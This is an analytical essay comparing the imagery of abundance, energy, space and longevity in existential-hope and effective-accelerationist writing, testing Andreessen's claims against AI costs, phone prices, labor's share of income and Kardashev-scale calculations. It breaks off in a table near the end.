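# Abundance, Energy, Space and Long Life: The Shared Imagery of Existential-Hope and Accelerationist Writing

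## The texts and where they came from

Existential hope is an idea about how good humanity's future could become, and also the name of a program at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Writers in both groups describe much the same good future, with cheap goods, vast energy, settlements beyond Earth and far longer lives. They disagree about existential risk, which is the chance of an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the expected value of its future. The idea of existential hope grew out of research on this risk, while the best-known accelerationist texts treat worry about it as an obstacle.

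Two of the texts treat existential risk differently. Moore (2018), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, described the newly opened ExistentialHope.com, a collection of 24 reading lists. One list covered life extension and mind uploading, another the long-term future of civilization, and a third the threats that could end it, with a directory of organizations working against them. Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, promised goods as cheap as pencils and descendants who live in the stars in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (hereafter the Manifesto). In a chapter headed "The Enemy", he puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralization.

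Both groups also agree on what pictures of the future are for. According to Moore, the site's mission was to make good futures more likely by getting people to imagine them clearly. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, similarly told the podcast host Steve Hsu that people steer the world toward whatever they expect, so it helps to expect something good. He calls this hyperstition, an idea that helps to make itself true because people believe it and act on it. Verdon goes further than the hope website's founders in thinking that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely. If he is right, publishing a reading list on threats does some harm.

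In this report, "hope writing" means the texts of the Foresight program and the research it builds on. "Accelerationist writing" means e/acc's founding posts, the Manifesto and texts that share their program. This second group is far from uniform, and two accelerationists can both write about settling the galaxy but disagree about whether any humans will go. Andreessen calls the union of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", and he insists that people will always be technology's masters. But in July 2022, Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author, Bayeslord, wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes) that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that consciousness will have to move into non-biological form if it is to spread to the stars. Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves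 post-humanists.

### Existential hope

The term "existential hope" comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) were trying to define existential catastrophe and arrived at existential hope in the process. They work through three definitions, using a story about a totalitarian regime to show why each change is needed.

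The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that leaves us with no surviving descendants. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and its surveillance rules out rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that most of the damage happened at the takeover, because from then on humanity was bound to die out eventually.

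The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a broader definition, which adds to premature extinction the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. This definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover, but it runs into trouble if people have a slight chance of escape. If the takeover then doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something we should avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it does count and humanity later escapes, we have called a temporary loss permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to the assumption that potential is either there or gone.

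Their own definition drops that assumption. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and a free future was certain before the takeover. If the regime seizes power and leaves a 1 percent chance of escape, expected value drops from 100 to 1, which is an existential catastrophe. If the regime then closes the last way out, expected value drops from 1 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe because it eliminates all the expected value that remained.

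If they escape instead, expected value jumps from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They define it as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe. Their examples from the past are the origin of life and, insofar as these were not inevitable, the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence. More generally, they count passing any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step that life is unlikely to get past on its way to a lasting civilization.

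In this paper, "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The paper doesn't mention cheap energy or starships, and its definition would work equally well for someone whose ideal future was a quiet planet of monasteries. The definition also doesn't mention speed. Deciding whether faster technology raises or lowers expected value requires beliefs about how likely the various outcomes are, and the two groups of writers differ in those beliefs.

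On these definitions, reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same thing, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves showed in a later survey, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Greaves imagines a development that would make the future far better and whose probability is neither very high nor very low. Suppose the future's expected value is 100 with the development and 10 without it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value today is then 55, and it rises by 45 if the development happens and falls by 45 if it doesn't. Both changes are large relative to 55, so success counts as a eucatastrophe and failure as a catastrophe. Anyone who improves the odds of success therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

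The overlap disappears when one outcome is nearly certain. If the chance of success is 99 in 100, today's expected value is 99.1, so success would add less than 1 while failure would take away about 89. A second exception depends on what we call an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet may qualify as a eucatastrophe, but never founding one is hard to describe as a catastrophe because it isn't an event.

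Greaves also questions how the 2015 paper sorted existing work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had classed efforts to avert specific threats as risk reduction, and efforts to make the world robustly prepared for any obstacle as existential hope. Greaves finds the link between general preparation and existential hope obscure. If the obstacles ahead are mostly dangers, such preparation is just an indirect way to reduce risk. Greaves considers it a somewhat open question whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that anyone can bring closer. The candidates in the literature are space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI, which are close to the familiar imagery of existential-hope and accelerationist writing.

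Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute started ExistentialHope.com in 2018 and named it after the paper. She wanted readers to give up fatalism for what she called "intelligent optimism", and to have things to do as well as read. Besides the lists on longevity, the far future and threats, Moore found one on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many effective altruists came to rank existential risk from AI among the most pressing problems, and e/acc later chose them as its opponents for that reason. In 2018, the site included both worry about extinction and enthusiasm for indefinite lifespans, with no sign that anyone thought they conflicted.

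A few years later, Duettmann's team rebuilt the site as a meeting place for people and projects, and its tone became less formal. The Foresight Institute's relaunch newsletter introduced a monthly "Hope Drop" with a podcast episode, digital art for sale as NFTs and small cryptocurrency prizes. Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, was the first podcast guest and expected major gains in human health and longevity within a century. She suggested a dog returning to active life after cryopreservation as an event that would inspire hope. The team offered 0.15 ether for the best story about such a day, and the same sum for a better word than "eucatastrophe", which people kept mistaking for an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe".

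By December 2026 the program had spread well beyond longevity and cryonics. According to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page, it aims to help people coordinate toward flourishing futures at a time when most attention goes to threats. It supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year as fellows. Its podcast has recently featured a mix of guests that an accelerationist podcast would be unlikely to invite. They have discussed choosing politicians by lottery, how Poland and Hungary are rebuilding their democracies, and AI deepfakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for his warnings about AI, argued that the safest AI might be one that is unsure what people want.

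In 2015, existential hope meant a chance, but Existential Hope's newsletter post *What if the future could actually be good?* defines it as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. A chance can be small however anyone feels about it, and someone who estimates it carefully might be discouraged, whereas a belief is something to adopt and spread. The program's staff still acknowledge uncertainty, adding that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed" and depend on what people choose to work on. But the newer wording is much closer to Andreessen, who ends the Manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch on a duty to be optimistic.

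### Effective accelerationism

E/acc began early in the Covid pandemic, when a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, several of them engineers at large technology companies, held late-night voice discussions about where civilization was heading. Four of them published a first newsletter post in May 2022, and one, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in a tweet he later conceded was a bit of a "shitpost". Nadia Asparouhova tells this story sympathetically in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Jezos recalled there that big companies were full of talented engineers who had been crushed by bureaucracy and had learned from public criticism to dislike themselves. He wanted an ideology in which the people who build things are the heroes.

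The name is a play on effective altruism, and Asparouhova calls it a jab. Two months later, Jezos and Bayeslord gave the movement a theory in the Notes. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by a flow of energy can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. From this they infer that the universe favors futures in which matter takes in more free energy and turns it into entropy. They see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive cases of this process, each quicker or larger than the last. They conclude that people should help the process along and keep governments from steering it. They think heavy regulation suppresses the variety the process depends on, and they say the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism hold the opposite view (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas).

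The last step is weak, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. A doctor might refuse to treat your mother's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Physics may well favor that outcome, but nobody would take this as a reason to help bring it about. Verdon and Bayeslord need a premise about value to get from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do, and they can't derive one from thermodynamics.

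The founders of e/acc were milder than their reputation in at least one respect. Asparouhova quotes Bayeslord saying that e/acc has nothing against work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that such work is valuable "reliability engineering". Verdon later told Hsu that Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate toward two extremes, so he took the position directly opposite the prevailing safety-minded view to create a second pole, whatever his own opinions were. He called his persona, Beff Jezos, an "instrumental character". The tweets are therefore poor evidence of what Verdon believes. The Notes are better evidence, because he describes them as a real attempt at philosophy, written in his last two weeks of vacation before he founded the chip company Extropic.

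Andreessen's Manifesto came out on 16 October 2023 and brought the program to a much larger audience. Andreessen never uses the name e/acc in the essay, but he says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He closes with a list of "patron saints" headed by the accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. He relies mostly on economics, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord rely on thermodynamics. He argues from falling prices, from the large share of an invention's value that goes to its users, and from the view that markets are the best available way to discover things. Readers can accept nearly all of this without any opinion about entropy, which probably helped his argument spread.

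e/acc received wide publicity that autumn, some of it unwanted. In November the OpenAI board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days, and many commentators described the affair as a fight between altruists and accelerationists. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, Molly White writes that the phrase entered the mainstream with this episode, and she dismisses both philosophies as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. In December, after a university forensics laboratory had matched the voices, Forbes revealed against his wishes that Beff Jezos was Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

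By 2026, observers disagreed about whether e/acc still existed. Some said it was mostly dead because hardly anyone mentioned it on Twitter or technology podcasts any more. One explanation was that everyone now agreed that AI mattered, so the label no longer distinguished anyone. Another was that its supporters had wanted an unregulated technology industry, had largely got one under the Trump administration, and had nothing left to ask for.

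Verdon partly agrees with the second explanation. "We won, right? At least for now," he told Hsu, adding that the pendulum might be swinging back. He gave the interview at a conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the people he calls doomers regularly gather, and said he had come to argue with them. He has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose rival d/acc proposal would speed up defensive technologies first. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode from the Manifesto's first weeks in which the two men answer listeners' questions. The repost is only slight evidence of continued activity, but it does suggest that the firm still stands by the text.

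The two views fit together reasonably well if e/acc was always both a label to put after one's name online and a set of positions about markets, regulation and AI. The label has faded, but the positions have outlasted it, and other people have begun to use the movement's vocabulary for purposes the founders never had. In September 2026, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argued on accelerationist grounds for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

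Verdon has also softened parts of his position. He now grants that some balance between central control and decentralization is important and that some regulation of AI might be acceptable one day, though he wants none for now. In the future he most fears, a world government takes over the leading AI laboratories, persuades everyone else that they can't be trusted with the technology, and uses one all-powerful AI to rule a population that wrongly believes it lives in a democracy. Progress stops, and eventually an asteroid that a more advanced civilization could have deflected kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord told nearly the same story in their 2015 paper, with a supervolcano instead of an asteroid, to argue against the extinction-only definition. Verdon's feared future is an existential catastrophe by their final definition, and he works hard to prevent it. He disagrees with the people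 at Lighthaven about which catastrophe is likely and whether their remedy would cause the one he fears.

### Common ancestors

The imagery is older than either camp. Christine Peterson and the engineer K. Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, and Peterson later co-wrote a popular book on the subject, *Unbounding the Future*. Around the same time, a group in California began calling themselves extropians. They wanted open-ended progress, much longer lives and expansion into space, and they resisted attempts to hold technology back. They were part of the wider transhumanist movement, whose adherents hope to overcome human biological limits by technical means. Bostrom and Hanson both wrote for the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and both appear on the hope website's reading list about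 the far future. Bostrom later made existential risk an academic subject, and Hanson later described the great filter, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord cite. Among the accelerationists, Andreessen counts the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil as one of his patron saints, and the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, echoes that of the extropians. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group the whole lineage under the acronym TESCREAL. Accelerationists also draw on the British philosopher Nick Land, from whom they take the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence with its own momentum, and in the Notes they criticize transhumanism for staying too attached to the human form. Hope writers kept that attachment, as well as the habit of asking what could go wrong, which Bostrom brought to the subject.

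## Abundance as falling prices and as a shared good

Writers in both groups promise abundance but mean different things by it. Andreessen means falling prices, and he explains step by step how technology and markets would bring them about. Hope writers usually mean that everybody has enough of what they need, including knowledge and a meaningful life. They say much less about how anyone would produce it all.

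### The Manifesto's argument

Andreessen begins by arguing that growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, and resource use has sharp physical and political limits, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He adds that technology probably drove the other two as well, by allowing societies to support more people and exploit more resources.

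Technology produces growth by letting people make more from less. If a factory can make the same shirt with less labor and cotton, its costs fall, and competition pushes it to pass much of the saving on to customers. They spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. Andreessen borrows Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for this cycle and thinks it can run indefinitely because human wants have no end.

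He thinks the cycle depends above all on intelligence and energy. He wants to put the two in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", starting with a thousandfold increase in energy. He doesn't describe how the loop would work, but presumably better AI would help engineers design cheaper power plants, and cheaper power would make AI cheaper to run. Once both are "too cheap to meter", he expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He points out that pencils are quite hard to manufacture, yet nobody gets angry if you borrow one and don't return it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase "too cheap to meter" in 1954 to describe the electricity of the future, but electricity in the US is still metered.

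The last benefit Andreessen expects from abundance is a larger population. He thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets. More people will have more ideas, which will improve technology and start the cycle again. But this brings back population growth, which he set aside at the start because it was dwindling. Birth rates are already very low in many of the countries where people can afford the most, and he doesn't explain why still cheaper goods would raise them.

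The claim that cheap intelligence and energy will make goods cheap also needs more support than it gets. Suppose that design, management and power make up 60 percent of the cost of a product, and that materials, machines and land make up the rest. If the first group became free, the price could fall by at most 60 percent. Andreessen could answer that people also use intelligence and energy to make the machines and extract the materials, so those costs would fall too. That's a reasonable answer over several decades, but over a few years the number of factories is limited, and goods they can't produce fast enough will be expensive however cheap intelligence is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about physical bottlenecks in his essays on abundance.

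### Markets as the answer on distribution

Andreessen writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices". He argues that a price cut amounts to a raise for everyone who buys the product. If you spend $100 a month on something and its price halves, you have $50 left over, just as if your pay had gone up by $50. This is right as long as your pay stays the same. Cheaper groceries won't make up for losing a job that paid $4,000 a month, so falling prices can measure abundance only alongside some claim about incomes.

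Andreessen makes two arguments about technology and work. The first is that markets pay workers according to what they add to production, so technology that makes them more productive raises wages. The second is the economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage: even someone who is best in the world at everything has limited time, and does better by concentrating on a few tasks and buying the rest from others. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". But he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable.

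Comparative advantage guarantees less than Andreessen suggests. It implies that everyone will have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for ten cents, and there's enough AI to go round, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than ten cents for that hour. He replies that AI will mostly expand what people can do. Most earlier machines did this in the long run. The crux is whether enough valuable work will remain that AI can't do almost as well for much less. Someone who hopes for intelligence too cheap to meter can't simply assume that people who now sell their intelligence will keep their wages.

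Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, writing that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value and society gets the other 98 percent, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure accurately reflects a 2004 working paper in which Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US economy outside farming had captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He reasoned that they keep around 7 percent at first, and that this share then shrinks by about a fifth each year. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a "miniscule fraction". The title refers to an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and soon finds that gold is cheap. Andreessen also compares innovation to alchemy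 when he calls AI "our alchemy".

Andreessen's conclusions from the figure are less secure. Nordhaus estimated how the gains are split between innovators and everybody else, but not how they are spread among everybody else. A small share for innovators is also compatible with great fortunes. If an invention is worth $100 billion and the split is 2 to 98, its owners get $2 billion and a billion users get $98 each. The result is also an average over half a century in which rivals could usually copy a good idea. A company with an AI that nobody could match might keep far more than 2 percent for far longer. Andreessen counts monopolies among his enemies, but he trusts markets to prevent them.

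### Abundance in hope writing

The Foresight Institute held a workshop in San Francisco on 27 February 2023, eight months before the Manifesto came out. Toby Ord, Robin Hanson and Christine Peterson were among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) summarizes the talks and presents six scenarios of good futures from the workshop, each less than a page long.

Much of the imagery would fit in Andreessen's writing. Three of the six scenarios feature clean or very cheap energy. In "Flying Cows", energy is unlimited and people ride flying electric bicycles over the countryside. In a scenario about living in space, cheap energy makes it possible to protect the environment and give everyone access to education. In "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia", artificial general intelligence and clean energy bring plentiful resources and long lives.

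The scenarios differ from the Manifesto in what they treat as a problem. In "Epistemic Revolution", AI lets people learn far faster, and the main difficulties are protecting privacy, distributing "the abundance of AI" equally, and preventing a few from controlling it. "Flying Cows" names the centralization of AI in corporations as one of two massive challenges, alongside climate change. "Good Singularity" includes the universal basic income that Andreessen rejects. Its signs of progress after ten years include fewer wars, "windfall trusts" and higher approval ratings for Congress, and it mentions no prices. "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing" hardly mentions material goods. It describes AI coaches that help people notice their biases and make choices that fit their deeper values.

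These writers therefore count knowledge, government and meaning among their goals, whereas Andreessen mostly expects them to follow once people are rich. He says he concentrates on material things because plenty gives people more freedom to choose how to live, including in religion and politics. Both sides can agree that cheap goods are a means to something else, but they disagree about how much of the rest will come without separate effort.

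The scenarios are vague about their biggest promises. "Good Singularity" includes a basic income but doesn't specify who pays for it or how large it is. It also includes a "true truth system" to keep institutions honest, but doesn't specify who would run the system or settle disputes over what's true. It is the only scenario that deals directly with speed, and in it technology advances at "an optimum rate". An accelerationist could accept that wording, because it leaves open whether the optimum is slower or faster than today's pace.

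"Paretotopia" has a different problem, which is that Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A society in which one person owns everything can meet that condition, since giving anything to the others would make the owner worse off. In the scenario everyone also benefits, but that is a separate requirement and harder to meet. Behind the scenario is a sensible argument that when the total is growing enormously, people may gain more by cooperating than by fighting over shares. Whether they would see it that way depends on whether they trust each other to divide the gains later, and the scenario includes no way to arrange that. It would be unfair to expect workshop scenarios to be as complete as finished essays, but these offer little help to a reader who wants to know how to reach the futures they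 describe.

Tushant Jha of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke the same day, in a talk listed as "Abundance of What?". According to Duettmann and Erkers, Jha asked what economies are trying to maximize, and noted that consumers' preferences can be inconsistent, so adding up what people buy may not reveal a clear goal. He compared several ideas of a good outcome, including well-being, the satisfaction of preferences, and the capabilities approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. Falling prices fit best with satisfying preferences, because they let people buy more of what they already want. They are a poorer guide to well-being or capabilities, since a person with a houseful of nearly free goods might still be lonely or have no vote.

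The program's recent output seems to have moved further from material plenty. Existential Hope published twelve newsletters between April and mid-June 2026. Five have titles or subtitles about AI, and three are about health, aging or fertility. Others deal with political polarization, choosing a career and what comes after an age of "sloptimization". None of the titles mentions energy, poverty or the cost of living. Titles are weak evidence, though, and one of the podcast guests was Peter Diamandis, who co-wrote the popular book *Abundance*.

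### Cheap intelligence and expensive phones

Andreessen names a measure that we can check against recent prices, and the price of intelligence has fallen as he hoped. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century before 1973. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could get 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

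Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The decline in price also slows, from about 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32 percent a quarter two years later. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may reflect a subsidy to users rather than better technology. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another. These doubts are much more about how far prices have fallen than about whether they have fallen.

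The same paper reports that while a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, running the best models of the day has become between 3 and 18 times more expensive each year, because they are larger and do more reasoning. Customers want the best models and use AI more as it improves, so total spending has gone up. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That money buys data centers full of memory chips, which phones and laptops also need.

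Phones, unlike pencils, are getting more expensive. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that the market research firm IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682, an increase of about half in two years. IDC names demand from AI data centers as the main cause, with AI orders and supply agreements now taking about half of the available memory capacity. In an earlier IDC forecast, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) wrote that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year.

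The average price of phones can rise even when no phone gets more expensive. In a market with equal numbers of $100 and $900 phones, the average is $500. If manufacturers stop making half of the cheap ones, the average rises 27 percent, to $633. Popal and colleagues found that companies were in fact dropping their cheapest models, and that sales of phones under $100 had fallen by almost 60 percent in the second quarter. Individual phones are getting more expensive too, since IDC expects every major brand to charge 10 to 30 percent more. And the shift toward expensive models is still bad news for anyone who hoped for goods as cheap as pencils, because the cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

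This is awkward for Andreessen because he uses the smartphone as an example. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and says the same holds for the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. Elsewhere he writes that anyone with a good attitude and "a cheap laptop" can contribute to technology. Cheap laptops are getting scarcer for the same reason as cheap phones. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now*, reports that memory costs are pushing affordable computers out of the market, and that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

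So a steep fall in the price of intelligence can, for a while, make other goods more expensive. Phones are close to the worst case because they compete directly with data centers for memory chips, which matter far less to the price of bread. Andreessen's promise also depends on cheap energy, where progress has been much slower. Lithium batteries, for example, have become cheaper, but Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast. Two bad years for phone buyers count against the expectation that cheap intelligence will quickly make everything else cheap, but they don't refute a claim about where prices will end up.

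The Manifesto already contains the accelerationist reply. High prices show entrepreneurs where they can make money by adding supply, and the new supply brings prices down again. On this view, entrepreneurs learn from a memory shortage that the world needs more memory factories. There is some evidence that producers respond. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that Broadcom's shipments of AI computing power doubled in a single quarter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a more general version of the argument, forecasting that digital services will become abundant while physical research lags behind, and that this gap will give people strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks.

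The reply is probably right about the direction, but the wait may be long. According to Gangwar, IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, with relief only in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. More supply also does not guarantee cheaper phones. If AI companies' demand for memory grows as fast as supply, the market can work exactly as Andreessen describes while phone buyers continue to be outbid. Falling prices are therefore a good measure of abundance only if we also consider which prices are falling and who pays them.

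### The share that goes to workers

Incomes matter as much as prices, and workers' share of US income has fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

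Labor's share began to fall about two decades before ChatGPT, so AI should not be blamed for most of the decline. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. He uses a different measure, by which the share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter. Economists disagree about the causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income.

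Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 130 and workers' share drops from 60 to 50 percent, their income still rises from 60 to 65. Andreessen promises higher wages, not a constant share, so the figures don't contradict his claim. They don't contradict Nordhaus's 2 percent either, because he measured how much of an innovation's value its creators keep, not how firms divide their income between wages and profits.

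The trend does make the question in the hope scenarios harder to put off. Andreessen's case that everyone gains from cheaper goods assumes that most people have a decent income, which for most means a wage. If AI eventually did most paid work, the gains would go first to the owners of the AI and the data centers. Others would depend on shares in them or on government transfers. Andreessen accepts transfers for the vulnerable, but in that world the vulnerable might include most of the population, and a welfare system large enough to support them would be hard to tell apart from the basic income he rejects.

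## Energy use and the Kardashev scale

Andreessen wants vast amounts of energy because he thinks it will make everything else cheap. Verdon goes further and measures a civilization's progress by how much energy it uses. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they command. Toby Ord uses the same scale in a book about existential risk. The scale has a formula, so we can calculate what some of the grander promises would involve.

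### Kardashev's types and Sagan's formula

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964, while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. His Type I was a civilization at about the level humanity had then reached, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the entire output of its star (4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy (4 × 10³⁷ watts). According to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), Kardashev calculated that, with growth of 1 percent a year, humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800.

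Many writers now use "Type I" for a civilization with as much power as its planet receives from its star. Gurses (2026) points out in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that this definition came after Kardashev's, and that its earliest known use dates from 1994. Humanity was already Type I in 1964 by Kardashev's definition but is still a long way from it by the later one.

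In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale. He suggested 10¹⁶ watts for Type 1.0, 10¹⁷ watts for Type 1.1 and so on, which gives the formula

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. If P is 10¹⁶, its logarithm is 16 and K is 1. Gurses puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, or about 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so humanity's K is 0.73.

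Each increase of 0.1 in K multiplies power by ten, so going from today's 0.73 to 1 would take more than 500 times as much energy as people use now. Energy use has grown almost fivefold since Kardashev proposed the scale, but this has raised K only from 0.66 to 0.73. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) projects that humanity will reach Type I around the year 2500 if growth continues at its pace since 1975.

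Kardashev wanted to help astronomers guess what they might detect, and a crude measure is good enough for that. Milan Ćirković warns against taking the scale's energy values literally in his review, *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016). The scale works less well as a measure of progress. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) puts humanity at about 0.7 and all life on Earth at 0.89, so by this measure plants and microbes contribute more than humanity does. A civilization that wastes most of its power also gets the same rating as one that uses the same amount well.

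### Who uses the scale

Verdon told Hsu that e/acc has a single metric of progress, the capture of free energy, and that for whole civilizations this metric is the Kardashev scale. He called climbing it "our destiny". When Hsu asked what he would tell a young physicist rattled by talk of AI doom, he said people should "follow the Kardashev gradient". A gradient is the direction of steepest increase, so Verdon means that people should spend their lives on whatever will most increase the energy that civilization captures. Émile Torres quotes an earlier use of the phrase, "climbing the Kardashev gradient", in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after the OpenAI boardroom fight of 2023.

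Torres also quotes Ord, who discusses the scale in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly one ten-thousandth of the planet's full capacity. That puts the full capacity at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about the amount of sunlight Earth absorbs, so Ord seems to be using the later meaning of Type I. He adds a fourth type, a civilization that harnesses the energy of the entire universe, at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, a billion times Kardashev's figure for a galaxy.

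Neither the Manifesto nor the text of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mentions Kardashev, but both contain the ambition behind his scale. Andreessen sets a target for energy use, while Verdon and Bayeslord urge people to look for energy beyond the solar system because "most free energy lies outwards". The explicit overlap is between Verdon's interviews and an appendix by Ord, a researcher on existential risk. They give the scale very different weight, as Ord uses it to show how much room humanity has to grow, while Verdon bases career advice on it.

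### A thousand times more energy

Andreessen wants to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have", then multiply our energy by 1,000, and do the same for everyone else. By "we" he presumably means Americans, who each use about 9 kilowatts, counting fuel as well as electricity, or around four times the world average. If 8 billion people lived that way, they would use 7.2 × 10¹³ watts. A thousand times as much is 7.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, which gives a K of about 1.1.

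He also expects the population to reach 50 billion or more. At the same rate, 50 billion people would use 4.5 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is over two and a half times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) gives as about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts.

| | Power in watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1964 (Kardashev's Type I) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
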